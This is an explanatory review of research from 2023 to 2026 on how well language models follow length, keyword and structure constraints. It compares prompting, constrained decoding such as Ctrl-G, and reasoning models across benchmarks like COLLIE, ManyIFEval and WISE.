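In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested control of both topic and structure in open models of about 7 billion parameters. They compared plain prompting with control methods such as FUDGE and NeuroLogic, which drafts a likely continuation for each candidate token and checks whether it meets the condition. Crowd workers rated the outputs from 1 to 10 for topic, sentiment and other aspects of style.

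Prompting generally scored highest. On a request for world news, the instruction-tuned model Mistral scored 7.89 with a plain prompt, against 7.14 with FUDGE and 7.21 with NeuroLogic. Text that Ashok wrote for comparison scored 7.84. The raters were generous, giving 6.79 even to output from a model given no topic, but their scores support the top of the 2023 ranking without relying on GPT-3.5 as a judge.

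The researchers used a program to check the length of outputs across five sets of prompts. Prompted Mistral produced exactly ten words 8% to 15% of the time, between five and ten words 50% to 82% of the time, and exactly three sentences 80% to 88% of the time. So it had some control over length and struggled mostly with exact word counts. The wording of the prompts may have made these harder, because the template asked for a number "between" two limits even when both were the same.

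Ashok and Póczos also report that no output had exactly two verbs. The same checks found almost no pronouns, which is surprising for continuations of stories about people. A faulty check could explain both results, so the verb score deserves little weight. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) cites Ashok and Póczos's work and the 2023 study as evidence that prompting fails to produce a desired sentence structure. But Ashok and Póczos counted words, sentences and parts of speech and did not ask for a particular syntax tree, so their tests leave the bottom of the ranking largely untested.

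*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for many kinds of condition on one scale, which the 2023 study does not. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, adds instructions to ordinary writing tasks, and a program checks whether each one was followed. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when given one instruction at a time.

| Instruction | Success rate |
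|---|---|
| Use no commas | 1.00 |
| Include given keywords | 0.98 |
| Use a keyword a given number of times | 0.96 |
| Number of paragraphs | 0.87 |
| Overall length | 0.81 |
| Number of sentences | 0.73 |
| "Specific character count" | 0.62 |

The last of these apparently concerns how often one letter appears, as in a sample prompt that asks for at least six uses of "m". Keywords are again easier than most counts, and paragraphs are easier to count than sentences, as they were for ChatGPT in 2023. But GPT-4o followed the ban on commas every time, though that is as hard a constraint as any. It also handled repeated keywords well, so a request that includes a number is not necessarily difficult. The difficult cases mostly require keeping a total across the whole text.

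GPT-4o's scores look much better than ChatGPT's 41% on exact word counts, but many of these instructions set only a minimum, which is easier to meet. The benchmark also includes only conditions that a program can verify, so it leaves out topic, sentiment and grammatical structure. Harada and colleagues had good reason to restrict it this way, because when they had GPT-4o grade responses to prompts with five instructions, it passed 82% as fully compliant, while the program passed 57%. If GPT-3.5 was similarly lenient as a grader, the topic and sentiment scores from 2023 are too high.

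GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time, but it followed all ten in a set only 21% of the time. If it had followed each of the ten 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would have followed the whole set about 54% of the time. The rest of the drop occurred because its success rate on each instruction fell to 85% when it had ten to follow. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate work before its final answer, scored 100% on single instructions and 78% on sets of ten at its highest setting.

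## Explanations, remedies and later tests, 2023 to 2026

Sun and colleagues doubted that large models fail at numerical planning mainly because of tokenization, which splits text into words and pieces of words. They thought the problem was that the models write from left to right without "looking back". They suggested having the model reason before it writes and steering its choice of tokens with tools like NADO, but tested neither. They thought reasoning was worth trying but expected that it would "not fundamentally solve the planning issue".

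"Looking back" is a loose phrase here, because the model does take account of its earlier words. It just can't revise them.

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this explanation. Its 2,080 requests often combine several conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. In July 2023, GPT-4 always succeeded in starting a sentence with a required word, but succeeded in ending with one only 40% to 60% of the time. All the models had trouble placing words at arbitrary positions in the middle. This is roughly what one would expect from a writer who can't revise, since every required word except the first needs planning.

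Generating text from left to right may explain why both ChatGPT and GPT-2 fell well short of perfect on word counts, but it can't explain why ChatGPT did worse, since both models work that way. The more likely reason is that GPT-2 had been fine-tuned for the task.

### Tokenization

Sun and colleagues accept that tokenization makes counting somewhat harder, because the model writes in pieces but has to count whole words. However, tokenizers commonly mark each piece that starts a new word, so the model can identify where words begin. Sun and colleagues also cite the earlier lyrics project as evidence that tokenization is not an insurmountable barrier, since a small model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, usually hit its syllable count even though tokens do not line up with syllables.

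Xu and Ma, two of the nine authors, later tested models on single words in *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024). They asked models four things about each of 500 English words: how often a given letter occurs in it, whether it contains a given string of letters, how long it is, and how many different letters it has. The best-known example of a letter-counting question is how many r's are in "strawberry". GPT-4o counted a letter correctly 82% of the time, compared with 35% for Meta's Llama 3.

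A common explanation for such mistakes is that the model receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens rather than as separate letters. To test this, Xu and Ma made the tokenizer split the word into single characters. Scores stayed about the same or fell. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters did not consistently help either.

Xu and Ma gave the models film reviews spelled out character by character. The models still judged most of them correctly as positive or negative, with only a small loss of accuracy. This partly counters the possible objection that models trained on ordinary tokens are bad at reading single letters. The experiment does not show how well a model trained on single characters from the start would count.

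Reasoning made a large difference. The simplest method was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its steps before it answers. Other methods had the model criticize and revise its answer, or produce several lines of reasoning and take a majority vote. All the methods improved the scores, and GPT-4o came close to 100% on all four tasks. Worked examples were less reliable, as they had been for word counts in 2023, and made GPT-4o clearly worse on two tasks. Fine-tuning Llama 3 to count a given letter doubled its score on that task, to 70%, but its score for counting different letters fell from 58% to 35%.

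In these letter-counting tasks, the model is given a word and only has to spell it out and count. Writing exactly five words ending in "town" also takes planning, because the model must choose words that complete a sensible sentence at the right point. The finding about tokens probably carries over, because tokens hide letters more thoroughly than they hide word boundaries. The success of reasoning is weaker evidence, since counting letters doesn't require this planning.

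### Steering the choice of tokens

Peng and Kung were on the team that developed the steering idea furthest. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which adds two components to a language model.

The first is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text from left to right and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For "five words ending in town", it needs a state for each number of words written so far, from zero to four, and each of the first four words moves it to the next state. If the fifth word is "town", it moves to an accepting state. Any other fifth word, or a sixth word, moves it to a rejecting state. The real automaton reads tokens, so it needs extra states for words made of several tokens. The automaton's state records exactly what the text still needs, but not which words sound natural.

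The second component estimates how likely the text is to end in an accepting state. Calculating this probability with the language model would take a lot of computation, because it would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. In this much cruder model, each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state depends only on the one before.

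That simplicity makes the sum manageable. Let F(z, s, t) be the chance of ending in an accepting state when, after t tokens, the hidden state is z and the automaton is in state s. At the last token, F is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 if it is not. For earlier positions,

F(z, s, t) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(x | z′) × F(z′, s′, t + 1),

where the sum covers every next hidden state z′ and every next token x, and s′ is the state that the automaton enters after reading x. The program starts at the end and works backwards, so it has all these values before the first word is written. During generation it weighs each candidate token by

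P(token | text so far, condition) ∝ P_LM(token | text so far) × P_HMM(condition met | text so far, token).

The first factor comes from the language model and the second from the hidden Markov model. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the products to sum to one.

Suppose the model has written "redemption in the" and must choose the fourth word. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

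| Fourth word | Language model | Chance of meeting the condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| old | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The language model alone gives "city" six times the probability of "old". But "town" rarely follows "city" and often follows "old", so after multiplication "old" is almost seven times as likely as "city". The sentence can then end naturally with "redemption in the old town".

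Ctrl-G gives zero probability to any token that would make the condition impossible to meet, so the finished text always complies. Simply blocking these tokens would also guarantee compliance, but would produce worse text. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park", while a program that only blocks impossible tokens produced a broken sentence with the phrase stuck on the end.

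Ctrl-G also improves on NADO, the tool the 2023 study recommended. NADO needs new training for each new family of conditions and does not guarantee that the output will meet them, whereas Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model needs training only once for each language model. On a keyword benchmark, a GPT-2 model guided by NADO included all the required words in 88.8% of its sentences, and one guided by Ctrl-G did so in 100%.

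Zhang and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to TULU2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with GPT-4. The systems had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, with up to three required phrases, a length range of at most 32 words, or both. Three people who did not know the conditions rated each passage from 1 to 5 for coherence and overall quality. A passage counted as satisfactory if it met the conditions and scored above 3. Each row of the table covers 100 stories.

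| Task | GPT-4: conditions met | GPT-4: satisfactory | Ctrl-G: conditions met | Ctrl-G: satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, length | 55% | 55% | 100% | 97% |
| Continue, length and phrases | 59% | 57% | 100% | 90% |
| Fill a gap, length | 20% | 17% | 100% | 78% |
| Fill a gap, length and phrases | 27% | 14% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4's continuations were rated higher on average, at 4.40 against 4.08 for Ctrl-G, but they often missed the conditions. Ctrl-G wrote better text when filling gaps, where the new text also has to fit what follows. Ctrl-G clearly met the conditions because of its steering, since TULU2 with only a prompt met both in 1% of its continuations.

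The team's selection method probably widened the gap between Ctrl-G and GPT-4. Each system produced 128 drafts per request, and the team kept the most probable one. Every Ctrl-G draft met the conditions, but GPT-4's most probable draft might break a condition that another of its drafts met. A program could have checked the drafts and kept a compliant one.

The length condition was also a range, not an exact count. But an automaton can also express "exactly five words, ending in town", so Ctrl-G would be guaranteed to meet the NPB's word-count conditions. It is less certain how natural the sentences would sound. Like other constrained decoding methods, Ctrl-G needs access to the model's token probabilities.

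*Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Peng co-wrote, describes a method that needs no such access. It checks a draft for missing keywords, asks the model for a second text that contains them, and has the two merged. For recipes with up to 15 required ingredients, the method raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 5% to 98%.

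### Reasoning before writing

In 2023, Yao and colleagues found that feedback improved GPT-4's results on COLLIE but did not solve the problem. GPT-4 met all the conditions in 50.9% of the requests at the first attempt. When they told it which conditions it had broken and asked it to try again, its success rate leveled off at 66% after three rounds, about the same as the chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed. The COLLIE task closest to the NPB, writing a sentence with fixed words at three positions, remained difficult.

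By 2025, reasoning models had nearly solved the COLLIE test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 scored 99.0% and o3 scored 98.4%, both at high reasoning effort. The smallest version of GPT-5 scored 96.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 65.8%.

These models differ in training as well as reasoning, and OpenAI gives no COLLIE score for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison. It also gives no separate scores for the 13 types of request, though with an average of 99%, few requests of any common type can have failed. Reasoning is still the most plausible main cause of the gap, because the gap is large and holds for small models too.

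If so, the 2023 prediction was too pessimistic. Reasoning models still write one token at a time, but they can write a draft in their working, count its words and start again before they commit to an answer. This lets them revise without any change to the architecture. The model still can't alter a word of its final text, so one could say that the planning problem remains in a "fundamental" sense, though this hardly matters to a user who wants a ten-word sentence.

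### Answers given without reasoning

Models that answer directly were still unreliable in 2026. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a test called WISE. In June of that year, they asked thirteen models 100 short factual questions and requested answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words", eleven of the models succeeded 49.5% of the time on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 82.3%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 62.7%, and Mistral Small was last with 24.7%.

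The average leaves out two Gemini models, whose saved answers were about three words long whatever the requested length. Zhan and colleagues could not rule out a fault in how their software collected those answers.

They turned reasoning off for GPT-5.5 but don't report the setting for the other models. Each output could have at most 120 tokens, enough for a twelve-word answer and perhaps one or two short drafts. Any visible working would have counted toward the length and spoiled the answer. Some models may have done a little hidden reasoning, but none had room for much, so the scores mostly measure direct answers.

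The 49.5% and ChatGPT's 41% on word counts in 2023 don't show that little had changed, because the tasks are too different. Unlike in the NPB, a model in WISE could begin and end as it liked, but it had to fit a correct fact into the space, and half the requests were for 10 or 12 words. The misses were also small, with answers off by an average of 0.71 words, including those with no error.

Six of the models wrote exactly the number of words requested 47% of the time on average, but they succeeded 89% of the time when asked for anything from 8 to 12 words.

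WISE was designed mainly to test whether the wording of a request matters when its meaning stays the same. The last column gives the same models' scores with the plain instruction.

| Wording | Success | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% | 49.5% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9% | 49.2% |
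| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% | 49.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% | 54.9% |

The worst wording cut the average by 30.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 24.0%. When asked for the chemical symbol for gold in five words, GPT-5.5 answered "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" under the plain instruction and just "Au" under the worst one. The instruction in the last row is positive and still lowered scores by 18 points, so negative wording does not fully explain the drop. The meaning was clear to people, as all five human judges agreed that "no length other than N words" requires exactly N.

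An inability to plan doesn't fully explain why models miss a count. A five-word answer takes the same planning however the request is phrased, so the extra failures under some wordings must come from how the models handle the instruction. A benchmark with a single wording, like the NPB, therefore partly measures how well that wording suits each model.

### Longer texts

Reasoning has helped less with long texts. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words and scored them out of 100 for how close they came to the requested length. The reasoning model o3-mini did best on exact targets, with 75.4, but no model stayed above 40 at 4,096 words and beyond. Models also misjudged how much they had written. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training small open models to count the words in their own outputs while rewarding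 them for hitting the target. On *LIFEBENCH* targets under 4,000 words, one model with 7 billion parameters rose from 54 to 81 with this combined training, and to 71 with the reward alone. Training models only to count barely changed how well they kept to a length.
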